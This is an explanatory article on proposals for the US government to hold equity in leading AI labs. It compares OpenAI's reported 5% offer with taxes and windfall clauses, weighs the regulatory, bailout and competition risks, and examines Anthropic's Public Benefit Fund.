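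Sanders's bill has stalled, which is some evidence against a claim that Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, made in June. He said momentum was with the people who want to nationalize the leading laboratories. Nationalization usually means the state takes over a company, and even Sanders would leave half the shares in private hands. But Karp was describing a political trend, which one stalled bill does not disprove. Axios warned readers not to dismiss the bill, because the White House was considering similar ideas on a smaller scale.

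DeHaven wants the government to give up the stakes it already has. Avi-Yonah thinks AI may need the kind of control that governments have long had over public utilities, such as electricity companies, without needing to own them. Since Karp spoke, the government has acquired stakes in more companies but has not nationalized an AI laboratory.

### How 5% of the shares compares with the 21% tax

A company that earns $100 of taxable profit owes $21 in federal corporate income tax. Its shareholders keep $79, and 5% of that is $3.95. With both the tax and the stake, the government would be entitled to $24.95. So for a profitable company, giving up 5% of its shares is roughly equivalent to a tax increase of four percentage points. In 2017 Congress cut the rate by more than three times that much, from 35% to 21%.

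The economist Dean Baker has proposed that companies give the government 21% of their stock instead of paying corporate income tax. As Avi-Yonah explains, Baker sees the government as already a kind of partner in every company, because it takes 21% of the profits and bears part of the losses, which companies can deduct from later profits. By that standard, a 5% stake is less than a quarter of what the government already has.

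But a company's taxable profit can be much smaller than the profit it reports to shareholders. Bearer-Friend and Polcz cite Tesla, which paid almost no federal income tax on more than $11 billion of income over three years. The government is harder to avoid as a shareholder, because a company can't pay its other shareholders or raise its share price without benefiting the government too.

Shares also give the government part of a company's rising value before there is any profit to tax. Investors pay capital gains tax on that increase only when they sell. ITEP, a research group that studies who pays taxes, supports ending several tax breaks for capital gains. That would raise taxes on wealthy investors in every industry, including investors in companies that had refused to give up 5%.

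Owning shares also has an advantage over a tax when companies earn profits abroad. Other countries tax what American companies earn there, and the United States usually collects less than 21% on those earnings. A 5% shareholder has the same claim on a dollar of after-tax profit whether it was earned in Germany or Ohio.

A tax on profits brings in cash every year, while shares may not, and it applies to companies that would rather not pay. Congress can also raise a tax rate later, but under a voluntary plan it could not take another 5% without the companies' consent.

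### A company with no profit for five years

Suppose a company worth $100 billion gives the public 5%. It loses $4 billion a year for five years, but its value rises to $300 billion because its prospects are good. From the sixth year it earns $20 billion a year before tax. Federal law lets it use those losses to offset up to 80% of a year's taxable profit, so its first tax bills are small.

| | Federal income tax | What 5% would receive if the company paid out all its profit |
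|---|---|---|
| Years 1–5 | Nothing | No cash, but the stake rises from $5 billion to $15 billion |
| Year 6 | $0.84 billion | $0.96 billion |
| Year 7 | $3.36 billion | $0.83 billion |
| Each later year | $4.2 billion | $0.79 billion |

If the fund sold its stake after five years, it would get $15 billion, while the tax would have raised nothing by then. The tax would not bring in that much until the tenth year. If the fund kept its shares, then from the seventh year on it would get less each year than the tax would bring in, and in practice much less, because few companies pay out all their profit.

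The example makes the stake look better than it should because it assumes the public still owns 5% at the end. A company that loses $20 billion has to get the money somewhere, and if it sold new shares, the public's stake would fall below 5%. If the company collapsed in year six, the tax would raise nothing and any shares the fund still held would be nearly worthless.

The government would collect the tax whether or not it owned shares, so Altman's offer would add to the public's income from a successful company. The comparison between a stake and a tax matters more for Congress, which could get as much from these companies by raising their tax rate by four points once they were profitable.

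### Taxes on AI use and promises to share profits

A tax on sales would raise money even from companies that make losses. In May 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested a "token tax" of perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue. Tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write, and AI companies usually charge businesses by the token. At OpenAI's recent annualized revenue of about $50 billion, a 3% tax would raise $1.5 billion a year, close to the $1.9 billion a year that a fund with 5% of OpenAI might have paid out at the March valuation. With the tax, the government would not have to sell anything to get the money.

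A charge on each token, instead of on revenue, would work badly. Token prices have fallen quickly, so a fixed charge would become a growing share of the price. Companies that run free models on their own computers might not pay it at all. A charge on either tokens or revenue would probably make AI more expensive for customers, and Bearer-Friend and Polcz worry that a high rate would put American companies at a disadvantage abroad.

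Robot taxes fall on employers that replace workers. The Swiss tax scholar Xavier Oberson has proposed taxing a robot's owner on the estimated salary its work would have earned. This could replace some of the income tax that governments lose when people lose their jobs. But one language model can do small parts of thousands of jobs at once, so a tax office would struggle to decide how many workers the model had replaced. The office would also have to avoid taxing ordinary software that makes people more productive.

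Senators Mark Warner and Ron Wyden have proposed raising taxes on AI data centers. Their plans would stop owners from deducting the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it, Thomson Reuters reports. The Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favors lower taxes on investment, objects that this could drive construction overseas and would rather tax the profits. Unlike Altman's plan, a tax on data centers would raise money from companies that rent out computers without developing AI themselves.

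Companies could also promise the public part of their profits without giving up any shares. OpenAI had a similar arrangement from 2019, when it limited investors' returns. The limit for the first investors was 100 times their money, and anything above the limit was to go to OpenAI's nonprofit. OpenAI removed the limits in its 2025 restructuring. A contract with the government would be harder to cancel than a company's own rules, but OpenAI would owe nothing under it until it had a profit to share.

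In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe, Ben Garfinkel (who later questioned Altman about shares at the GovAI seminar) and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. In their example, a company would give nothing on profits up to 0.1% of the world's economic output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that.

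World output is about $120 trillion a year, so a company would owe nothing on its first $120 billion of profit. OpenAI, which is losing money, would owe nothing. But a company that earned $2.4 trillion in a year would owe about $250 billion, while a 5% shareholder would receive at most $120 billion. The windfall clause would raise more money than Altman's plan if AI made one company richer than any in history, and very little otherwise. The money was also meant to benefit humanity in general, which is closer to OpenAI's stated mission than a fund for Americans.

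### Did anyone explain why 5%?

Axios and Reuters reported the 5% figure without giving a calculation behind it, and June's 1–5% range came without one too. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, whose academic work is behind Sanders's bill, didn't give a number either. They wrote that the rate would largely be a political question, but thought it should be high enough to give the public a voice in company decisions and to compensate workers and creators, and low enough not to drive away private investors.

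A 5% stake does well only on the last of those standards. It would be tiny as compensation for lost wages, and it would give the public little voice in a company that a foundation controls. If control is the aim, the size of the stake may hardly matter, since a golden share would be enough. Avi-Yonah thinks the government should have one in each leading AI company.

The right share is hardest to work out if the money is supposed to pay people for their data, because someone would have to estimate how much of a model's value comes from the training data and how much from its engineers, chips and investors. Courts have approved one such settlement, though. Clearview AI, which collected photographs of faces from the internet for a search tool, agreed to give the people in its database a 23% stake, as Bearer-Friend and Polcz note. Clearview was a small company that depended on the photographs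 and was short of cash, so the figure is a poor guide to what OpenAI owes. But it is more than four times what Altman suggested, and the people whose data Clearview had used were represented in the negotiations.

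## Could the government regulate companies it partly owns?

Governments often regulate companies they own, and research suggests that they are somewhat more lenient with them than with other companies. Most of that research covers companies in which the state holds all or much of the stock, so the effect of a 5% stake in OpenAI would probably be smaller. Who would hold the shares matters more. The worst choice would be the Commerce Department, because it also tests AI models.

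### Would officials go easier on OpenAI?

Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, a digital-rights group, warned that the government would be "a shareholder and a regulator at the same time", according to WinBuzzer's *OpenAI Pitches Government Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026). Suppose federal testers find that a new OpenAI model is unusually good at cyberattacks and want another month to study it. The delay costs OpenAI sales and may let a competitor get ahead, so its shares lose value. If the government owns some of those shares, it loses money too, which gives officials another reason to allow the release.

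With a 5% stake, the money alone would give the government only a weak reason not to delay a model's release. If the delay cut OpenAI's value by $10 billion, the fund would lose $500 million, or $1.46 per American. The federal government spends that much in less than 40 minutes. A serious attack using the model could cost the government far more, and would also hurt OpenAI's share price.

The government already has a financial interest in companies it doesn't own, because it taxes them. *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* points out that Britain promoted electric cars despite collecting a lot of tax on fossil fuels, and that governments tightly restrict cigarettes while taxing them. The comparison is weaker while OpenAI has no profits to tax, because a stake would give the government a financial interest in the company's value years sooner.

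Officials may also care about a share price for reasons other than revenue. A company's tax returns are confidential, but anyone can look up the price of a listed stock, and Trump has boasted about the government's gain on Intel. A delay that wiped billions off a public stake would bring bad publicity to whoever ordered it. This pressure would increase as the fund grew, so it is hard to have both a large public benefit and impartial regulators. A fund with 50% of OpenAI could pay citizens ten times as much, but it would also lose ten times as much from each delay.

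An independent fund with non-voting shares would remove much of the conflict of interest, because the people responsible for its returns would have no say over testing. If Lutnick's department held the shares instead, as it does with Intel, he would be responsible for both the shares' value and CAISI, the center that tested GPT-5.6. Even with an independent fund, the president would oversee the testers and might want the fund to do well.

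### What happened in other industries

The most detailed American evidence comes from the regulation of air pollution and drinking water. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) compared public and private facilities that do the same work under the same federal rules. It used Environmental Protection Agency data on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and on 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013, and adjusted for differences such as past violations and the income of the surrounding area.

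Public power plants and hospitals were about 9% more likely than private ones to break clean air rules, and about 20% more likely to be high-priority violators. Public water utilities had 14% more health violations than private ones and 29% more failures to test or report properly. When facilities broke clean air rules, regulators were about 20% less likely to fine the public ones. Public violators were also slightly less likely to face other penalties, but those differences could be due to chance.

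The reasons for this pattern mostly don't apply to OpenAI. A public hospital has to ask politicians for money to fix its equipment, and fining it takes money from the public the regulator is trying to protect. If the government fined OpenAI $100 million, the Treasury would collect all of it, while a fund with 5% of the shares would lose about $5 million.

A partly public AI company might still find it easier than a private one to get an inconvenient rule changed, because of its political connections. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, lost several court and administrative battles over the environmental effects of its Tellico Dam, then got Congress to exempt the project.

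European telephone companies are a closer match for OpenAI, because many of them were owned partly by the state and partly by private shareholders. *The Effects of Public Ownership & Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes*, by Edwards and Waverman, examines the fees that new phone companies in the European Union paid the established ones to connect calls. Regulators set these fees, and high fees helped the established companies. Public ownership of the established company led to higher fees, but the effect was weaker where the regulator was more independent of the government.

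CAISI has little such protection. It belongs to a department whose secretary the president can dismiss, and companies take part in its tests voluntarily. The European study suggests that ownership would distort this kind of regulation more than most, but the governments it covers were "substantially invested" in their phone companies, and a 5% stake would hardly count as substantial.

Japan shows that a minority stake can coexist with weak regulation. Its finance ministry owns about a third of Japan Tobacco and also oversees the tobacco business. Japan did not broadly restrict smoking in restaurants and bars until 2020, and even then exempted many small ones. The stake is unlikely to be the only reason for the weak regulation, since tobacco farmers also have influence and the government collects tobacco taxes.

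A similar suspicion arose in the United States about General Motors (GM). In early 2014, about two months after the Treasury sold its last GM shares, the company began recalling cars whose faulty ignition switches could shut off the engine and disable the air bags. Roll Call's *Critics of GM Bailout Wonder Whether Government Ownership Hindered Response* (2014) reports that Peter Flaherty, president of the National Legal and Policy Center, urged Congress to examine whether federal ownership had influenced the failure to act sooner.

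The evidence mostly suggests that the safety agency missed GM's air bag defect for reasons other than the government's stake in the company. According to Automotive Fleet's *DOT Audit Criticizes Federal Safety Investigations* (2015), the agency first looked at the air bag failures in 2007, two years before the government owned any of GM. Evidently, the agency could miss the defect without a financial interest in the company. The audit blamed poor data analysis and problems with staffing and training.

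### How Norway keeps the roles apart

Norway is the usual model for separating a fund from politics. Its parliament sets the rules for the country's $2 trillion oil fund, the finance ministry acts as owner, and a branch of the central bank chooses the investments and votes the shares. The fund can hold no more than 10% of any company's voting shares.

Norway avoids most of the conflict between owning and regulating companies by investing its oil fund abroad. The fund may not buy shares in Norwegian companies, so other governments regulate nearly everything in its portfolio. The US government, by contrast, regulates all the companies that would contribute shares to an American AI fund.

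A better comparison is Equinor, the oil company in which the Norwegian state owns 67%. Since the early 2020s the trade ministry has held the shares, while the energy ministry makes oil policy and a separate agency enforces offshore safety rules. For decades before that, the energy ministry both held the shares and made oil policy.

Norway still cares about the value of its investments despite the separation. The oil fund's ethical rules allow it to exclude companies. In November 2025 parliament suspended new exclusions while it reviewed the rules, after the finance minister warned that they could force the fund to sell its shares in large American technology companies.

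The United States tried something similar after rescuing the insurer AIG in September 2008. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York put the government's AIG shares, which carried 77.9% of the votes, into a trust run by three trustees who could not work for the bank or the Treasury. *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (Brown and Clowers, 2009), testimony from Congress's auditor, explains that a trust reduces conflicts of interest but makes the government less accountable for managing the investment. The AIG trustees weren't fully independent, because they needed the New York Fed's approval to sell the shares.

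Congress could put an AI fund under a similar board, outside any department that tests or buys AI models. Hillman suggested on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that a group "somewhat insulated from politics" might run such a fund, but added that this "may be too much to ask."

The government could also leave some of the regulation to another body. In the week of the Financial Times's story, Altman proposed a US-led international forum to set AI standards. Axios thought this might let the government invest while playing a smaller role in regulation. But if the US led the forum while owning 5% of the main American labs, other countries would have good reason to doubt its neutrality.

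### Would a stake make a bailout more likely?

If OpenAI were about to fail, a government that owned shares would stand to lose money, and voters might blame officials for wasting a public asset. Lenders who expected a rescue would charge OpenAI less interest, which would encourage it to borrow more and make a failure more expensive. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned in its *Statement on the Trump administration’s proposed stake in OpenAI* that companies with government stakes might look for bailouts if an AI bubble burst.

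The obvious precedent is the stakes the federal government took in 2008–09, but it received those shares in return for rescuing the companies. It had owned no shares in AIG, Citigroup, GM or Chrysler before the financial crisis. Herbert Allison told Congress that the government was a shareholder "reluctantly and out of necessity" (*Written Testimony of Herbert M. Allison, Jr., Assistant Secretary for Financial Stability*). More than 700 institutions received money from the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), but the government took ownership stakes in only five large companies (Congressional Research Service, *The Role of TARP Assistance in the Restructuring of General Motors*).

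| | Government's stake | Who held it | Directors the government chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG (2009) | 77.9% of the votes | An independent trust | None directly, since the trustees voted the shares |
| GM (2009) | 60.8% | Treasury | 10 of 13 |
| Citigroup (2009) | About 34% | Treasury | None |
| Chrysler (2009) | 9.9% | Treasury | 3 of 9 |
| OpenAI (proposed) | Up to 5% | Not decided | Not decided |

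Once the government had put money into a company, it often put in more. Citigroup received $25 billion in October 2008 and another $20 billion that December. The New York Fed agreed to lend to AIG in September 2008, the Treasury invested $40 billion in November, and it made almost $30 billion more available the following April. Owning a stake may have made the government more willing to rescue these companies, but the worsening crisis could also explain the extra money. Officials had first helped AIG because they feared its collapse would bring down other companies, and they still feared that when they increased the aid.

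For a 5% shareholder, a rescue would usually be a bad investment. Suppose the government could spend $50 billion to prevent a collapse that would cost OpenAI's shareholders $200 billion. The fund's share of that loss would be only $10 billion. A president who spent the money would need another reason, one that would exist even if the public owned no shares, such as protecting the suppliers and lenders who are counting on OpenAI's $665 billion of spending commitments.

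A more realistic danger is that investors would expect the government to rescue the companies. *Did TARP Distort Competition Among Sound Banks?* found that, among banks that received no TARP money, depositors demanded less compensation for risk from those that had seemed more likely to get it. The mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also borrowed cheaply for decades because investors assumed the government would back them, although it owned no shares in them and did not formally guarantee their debts. The government rescued both companies in 2008.

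Investors might make the same assumption about OpenAI. Congress could bar the fund from putting more money into the companies it partly owned, which would make a rescue look less likely. But a later Congress could quickly repeal that ban. In 2008, Congress passed the rescue law less than three weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed.

### Would it put smaller companies at a disadvantage?

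If customers and lenders think Washington will protect OpenAI, they may prefer it to a startup with a better product. Something similar seems to have happened with banks. Berger and Roman (2015), in *Did TARP Banks Get Competitive Advantages?*, compared changes at banks that took TARP money with changes at other banks over the same period. The TARP banks gained market share and market power (the ability to charge more than a service costs to provide), perhaps mainly because people saw them as safer.

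A summary by the CFA Institute (2016), an association of investment professionals, puts the gains at about 9% in market share and 75% in market power, relative to average levels. Most or all of the gains went to banks that repaid the money early and so stopped paying for it. OpenAI would get no federal capital and could not take back its gift, so its advantage would probably be smaller. The evidence from banks is also mixed. *Did TARP Distort Competition Among Sound Banks?* found no sign that banks more likely to be rescued took market share from other banks.

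If every leading lab contributed, as Altman proposes, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be on a similar footing because they would all have the same public shareholder. The plan would do little for a startup too small to count as leading. Even if the startup also gave up 5%, its shares would be a tiny fraction of a fund worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so officials would have little financial reason to care whether it survived.

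Open models are a harder case. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can run the model without paying the developer. That limits what OpenAI can charge, so a fund holding shares in OpenAI and Anthropic would lose money whenever a good free model appeared. Officials may have sound security reasons to restrict open models, since nobody can recall one after its release. But if they also had an interest in the fund, the public couldn't easily tell whether they had restricted open models for security or to protect the fund.

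Owning part of every lab could also weaken competition between them, because an investor in several rivals gains little when one takes customers from another. The economists Azar, Schmalz and Tecu estimated in 2018 that overlapping ownership of airlines had raised fares by 3–7%, though other economists dispute this. A fund without voting rights could do little to discourage competition, though. Weaker competition might even improve safety, since labs racing each other have less time for testing.

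A broader portfolio, like the one in OpenAI's April paper, would help with most of these problems. Companies that use AI benefit from cheap models and competition between labs, so a fund that also owned shares in those companies would have less reason to favor the labs over everyone else.

### Could officials use the shares to steer AI companies?

Officials could also use a stake to pressure the company. Thierer argues that ownership would give politicians more leverage over what AI models produce. A president who disliked ChatGPT's answers about an election could have the fund complain to the board, oppose reappointing directors, or threaten to sell its shares. Officials could use the same methods to get better terms on a military contract or to get a data center built in a politically useful state.

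When the Treasury owned shares in the carmakers, it promised to stay out of daily management and to vote only on major questions, such as mergers and the choice of directors. But members of Congress contacted the Treasury about plans to close car dealerships, and Brown and Clowers expected such pressure to continue as long as it owned shares. Chrysler also had to keep a minimum level of production in the United States.

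The best reply is that officials don't need shares to do any of this. In March 2009 the government forced out GM's chief executive, Rick Wagoner, while it was still only a lender to the company. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards of "ideological neutrality", which pressured AI companies through their contracts. The export controls on Anthropic in June 2026 did more damage than a 5% shareholder could.

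Pressure from a shareholder is harder to recognize and challenge than pressure from a regulator. A company can sue under the First Amendment if a regulator threatens it over its speech. But when a shareholder asks the board to reconsider a product, the request usually looks like ordinary business, even if the shareholder's managers owe their jobs to the president.

Users couldn't sue OpenAI itself for censorship under the First Amendment if ChatGPT stopped discussing their political views. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court held that Amtrak had to respect the First Amendment because Congress had created it for public purposes and the government had permanent power to appoint most of its directors. A 5% stake in OpenAI would meet neither condition.

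Legal safeguards could reduce the danger, but their record is not very encouraging. In *When the Government Is the Controlling Shareholder*, Kahan and Rock examined non-voting stock, independent directors, trusts and separate management companies as ways to limit political interference, and concluded that none offered "robust protection" to the other shareholders. They were writing about companies the government controlled, where the temptation to interfere is much greater than it would be with a 5% stake. A contract like Intel's, which requires the Commerce Department to vote with the board on nearly everything, might work better for a small stake because the company could enforce it in court.

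### Could public ownership make AI safer?

Labs under pressure from competitors and investors may release models too early. A public owner wouldn't have to maximize profit, so it could accept a delay that other shareholders would resist. Sanders's bill partly relies on this idea, since the directors chosen by its public commission would have to promote public safety. But a public owner can slow a release only if it has power over the decision, such as votes, access to information or a veto. No published account describes OpenAI offering any of these.

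A 5% stake would give the fund little influence through voting. Shareholders normally elect directors and don't approve product releases, and at OpenAI the foundation appoints the directors. The fund would have one modest legal power, which is that it could sue over OpenAI's public purpose without help from other investors, because its stake would meet Delaware's 2% threshold, but a court case would take much longer than a model launch.

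Access to information would be more useful. A public owner concerned with safety would want the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, reports of serious incidents, and details of how OpenAI uses powerful models internally before releasing them. Delaware law lets shareholders inspect some records, such as board minutes, if they have a proper purpose, but it gives them no general right to a model's test results.

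Once OpenAI was listed, insider trading law could prevent the fund from selling shares if it knew before other investors that an important model had failed a safety test. Giving safety test results to CAISI would make more sense, because it has no shares to sell and can also test models from labs that never joined the fund.

A veto would give the public the most power. Through a golden share, the government could block the release of any model that exceeded an agreed level of danger, regardless of the size of its stake. In practice this would be a licensing system created by contract, covering only the labs that agreed to it. Unless the contract was very precise, a president could use the veto for purposes other than safety. Congress could give a regulator the same power over every lab without the government taking any shares. Altman wrote in the Financial Times that week that "citizens and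 their elected representatives must make the rules".

Under commitments that Delaware's attorney general secured in OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, the safety committee of OpenAI's foundation can halt the release of a model. On safety questions, the directors of OpenAI's business may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. If they follow that rule, a 5% public stake without special rights shouldn't change their safety decisions. The government's testers have no such rule, so the conflict of interest would be greater for the government than for OpenAI.

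## Did other AI companies follow, and what came of the offer?

By early December 2026, none of the companies Altman wanted to join him had publicly agreed to give shares to the US government, and OpenAI had not handed over any of its own. Anthropic came closest. In October it put 5% of its shares into a fund for the public benefit, but Anthropic owns the fund, and its board decides who gets the money.

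### How the other companies responded

News of the talks about government stakes reportedly surprised Anthropic in June. NOTUS and CNBC heard at the time that the company was not discussing equity with the administration. Anthropic did support wider ownership in principle. Its June policy paper proposed "universal pre-distributive capital accounts" alongside national sovereign wealth funds. Everyone would have an account holding investments in their own name. The accounts are "pre-distributive" because they give people assets that earn income, instead of taxing income after others have earned it.

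These accounts resemble Bessent's plan for Trump accounts more than Lutnick's single fund, although a universal scheme would include adults. Someone would still have to supply the first investments. Anthropic could recommend the accounts without promising to contribute its own stock, so publishing the paper did not mean it had accepted Altman's plan.

Meta did not back the idea, and there is no public record of Google, Microsoft or xAI promising shares to a national fund. Google and Meta had less reason than OpenAI to offer a stake, since both were profitable and didn't need to sell new shares to survive.

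xAI's parent, SpaceX, did at least discuss donating stock to Trump accounts. What came of it publicly was a personal gift from its president, Gwynne Shotwell, worth about $320 million. That is less than half a percent of what 5% of SpaceX would be worth, and it came out of Shotwell's own shares.

Some of the big technology companies would bear part of the cost of other labs' gifts even if they gave no shares of their own. Microsoft is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, so its stake would be diluted if OpenAI issued new shares to the government. Google and Amazon are in a similar position with Anthropic. Google held 13.4% and Amazon 14.6%, according to the final prospectus cited in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). If Anthropic gave away everything in its new fund at early December prices, Google would lose roughly $13 billion, about 6% of what a gift of 5% of Alphabet would cost.

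### What Anthropic put into its fund

Anthropic announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund on October 18, a month before its IPO. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, described the pledge as coming amid an increasingly negative public reaction to AI. Anthropic therefore had some of the same reasons to want goodwill that OpenAI had in July.

The fund is a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic wholly owns. In its announcement, *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic said it chose an LLC over a tax-exempt charity so that it could switch between forms of giving. It might make large donations to nonprofits or pay "specific populations" directly, and its main example was workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Anthropic promised not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving in any country. That promise does not cover the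 rest of the company's money, and in 2026 Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

Anthropic reported on October 26 that it had contributed 846,840,960 Class N shares, equal to 5% of its fully diluted shares on June 30. The figure appeared in its S-1, the document a company files with the securities regulator before an IPO. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), an explanatory site that discloses it was built with Claude, quotes the passage.

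Class N shares are non-voting. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that they carry the same financial rights as the Class A shares the public can buy, and that they generally become Class A shares when their owner transfers them to an outsider. A charity that received some of the fund's shares would therefore normally get votes, but not much power, because Anthropic's seven founders together control 50.1% of the general shareholder vote through a special share.

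The value of the fund's holding has moved a good deal since the IPO.

| Date (2026) | Share price | Value of the fund's shares |
|---|---|---|
| November 18, offer price | $83.00 | $70.3 billion |
| November 19, first day's close | $97.17 | $82.3 billion |
| November 23, close | $87.64 | $74.2 billion |
| December 4, 9:47 a.m. | $114.44 | $96.9 billion |

The offer price comes from Anthropic's IPO pricing announcement (2026), and the two November closing prices come from Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026). The latest price comes from 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026), a Chinese-language market report on the stock's record high that morning and its quick fall afterward.

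At the December 4 price, the fund's shares were worth $97 billion, more than twice what 5% of OpenAI was worth in July. But Anthropic couldn't quickly turn them into that much cash. The fund holds nearly 850 million shares, and the largest IPO on record sold 980 million. Selling even a quarter of the fund's shares at once would probably push the price down.

The fund's stake in Anthropic fell to roughly 4.5% on a fully diluted basis after the company's IPO and a concurrent private sale. Anthropic sold about 956 million new shares in the IPO, and its banks used their option to buy another 147 million. In the private sale, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and four other companies bought $26 billion of stock, which would be about 313 million shares at the offer price.

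### How the fund could grow

Unlike the reported OpenAI proposal, Anthropic's plan includes a way to offset dilution. The board may issue the fund up to another 2% of the company each time the share price reaches a new milestone. The first milestone is $124.50, which is 50% above the IPO price. Each later milestone is 50% above the previous one, so the next two are $186.75 and about $280.

The announcement described the steps more loosely, as 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value "above a set baseline". That could have meant equal steps of $41.50, with the third at $207.50. In the S-1, the increases compound, so the third milestone is about $73 higher. The S-1 also uses the share price instead of the value of the whole company, which seems sensible because a company can become more valuable by selling new shares without making its existing owners richer.

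According to Token Runner, the board can add shares only if the existing shares have closed above the milestone on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days. Their average price over the ten days before the new shares are issued must also be above it. On December 4 the price touched $124.17, 33 cents short of the first milestone. Even if it had closed above that milestone every day from then on, the board could not have added shares until about the middle of April 2027.

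The first step would be worth more than $45 billion at $124.50 a share. Over three steps, the fund could receive contributions totaling 11% of Anthropic, although new share sales would keep reducing its actual percentage. By then the company would be worth over $5 trillion, about as much as Apple in November 2026.

The board has discretion over every step of these additions, and may add less than 2% or nothing even if the price condition is met.

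Anthropic compared the arrangement to the equity awards that technology companies often give executives when the share price rises, but wrote that it was directing the equity to the public benefit instead. Investors might accept the plan partly because they are used to giving up a few percent of a company in return for large gains, and here they would do so only after the share price had risen by half.

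### How much of the "roughly 20%" is new

Anthropic also calculated in its announcement that roughly 20% of its shares would be dedicated to the public good. That total included the fund's 5%, which was the only new part, as well as the founders' earlier pledges to give away 80% of their holdings and a program that matches employees' donations.

The figure is about right, or slightly high. The Associated Press valued the founders' pledges at $112 billion at the offer price, or about 8% of Anthropic's fully diluted shares in June. Canelakes reports TechCrunch's estimates for employees' pledges and the company's matching shares, which come to nearly 5%. Adding the fund brings the total to just under 18%.

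Nearly half of that is not legally binding. In the S-1, Anthropic called the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of what they intend to do. The phrase does not apply to the Public Benefit Fund, which already holds its shares but has other weaknesses.

### Did the shareholders approve it?

On October 18, Anthropic announced that the 5% contribution was "subject to stockholder approval". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported three days later that the company was still seeking approval. On October 26, Anthropic wrote in its S-1 filing that it had contributed the shares. Token Runner found no mention of a stockholder vote in the filing.

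Shareholders most likely approved the gift during those eight days. Anthropic was still private, and Delaware law lets a private company's shareholders approve a decision in writing without holding a meeting. The founders and a few large investors could have done that in an afternoon. The company may instead have gone ahead because its lawyers decided it didn't need a vote, or it may have made the contribution conditional on later approval.

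This gap matters less than it may seem, because anyone who bought shares in the IPO could read about the fund first, and a shareholder who opposed it had good reason to speak up before the listing. But if a company says a gift depends on its shareholders' consent, it should tell them whether it got that consent. The S-1 also lets the board decide on later additions, so shareholders may not get to vote on the next 2%.

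Anthropic's timing supports the argument that a company can give shares away more easily before it goes public, which OpenAI could still do.

### When would the public receive anything?

The public owns nothing in the fund yet. Anthropic owns the fund, which owns shares in Anthropic, so the company in effect holds its own stock. Under the accounting treatment quoted by Token Runner, the shares are legally outstanding but do not count as outstanding in Anthropic's accounts while its subsidiary, the fund, holds them.

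Anthropic's fund is better described as a reserve of shares for future gifts than as a gift of $97 billion. Suppose a company with 100 shares issues five more to a subsidiary it wholly owns. The outside shareholders still own everything, because they own the company and the company owns the subsidiary. If the subsidiary sells the five shares and keeps the cash, that cash belongs to the company, as it would after an ordinary share sale. The outside shareholders make a gift only when the subsidiary gives the shares or the cash to someone else.

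Anthropic had not announced a schedule for those gifts by late November, according to Canelakes. The board decides on payouts and may transfer, donate or sell the shares until it approves a governance structure for the fund. Anthropic promised to publish more about the structure in the coming months.

A charity would have less freedom to wait. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their investments each year, which on $97 billion would be nearly $5 billion. They also have to publish their grants, and state attorneys general can sue them for misusing their assets. A company-owned LLC has none of these duties. Anthropic has a fair reason for wanting flexibility, particularly if it wants to pay individuals directly, but the same flexibility would let it do very little for years.

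The fund will also have to sell shares to pay for anything large. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) titles his section on the company's dividend policy "There Will Be No Dividends".

The fund could spend far more than Anthropic has committed to three existing programs: $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on work, $150 million to a fellowship that places people in nonprofits, and $50 million to charities in the San Francisco area. If the fund paid out 4.5% of its early December value, it would spend about $4.4 billion in one year, 11 times their combined total.

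### How the fund compares with OpenAI's proposal

| | OpenAI's reported proposal | Anthropic's fund |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the shares | A public fund, with managers not yet chosen | Anthropic's board |
| Who benefits | Americans, probably through a dividend | Whomever the board chooses, perhaps including people abroad |
| Can the public demand payment? | Yes, if Congress wrote that into law | No |
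| How the stake changes | Shrinks when OpenAI issues shares | Shrinks too, but the board may add to it |
| Can the company take it back? | Probably not after the transfer | Apparently yes, until the shares or money leave the fund |
| Does it need Congress? | Yes, to pay citizens | No |
| Status in December 2026 | No known transfer | Shares contributed, no payout schedule |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, chooses four of the company's seven directors. The founders control the general shareholder vote, which fills the other three seats. Trustees who would not profit from keeping money inside the company therefore choose a majority of the directors who decide on payouts.

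The trust's independence has limits. Existing trustees choose new ones, so the public has no say. Mowshowitz also points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The directors have to look after the company as well as the fund. They could, for example, prefer to help groups whose support Anthropic wanted, or hold back a payment because selling shares might lower their price.

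*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that experts think Anthropic's governance gives it wide leeway to judge whether it is benefiting society. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test would come when public benefit "becomes costly". The fund will face a small version of that test when the board first has to choose between a large payout and the interests of shareholders who bought at $83 or more.

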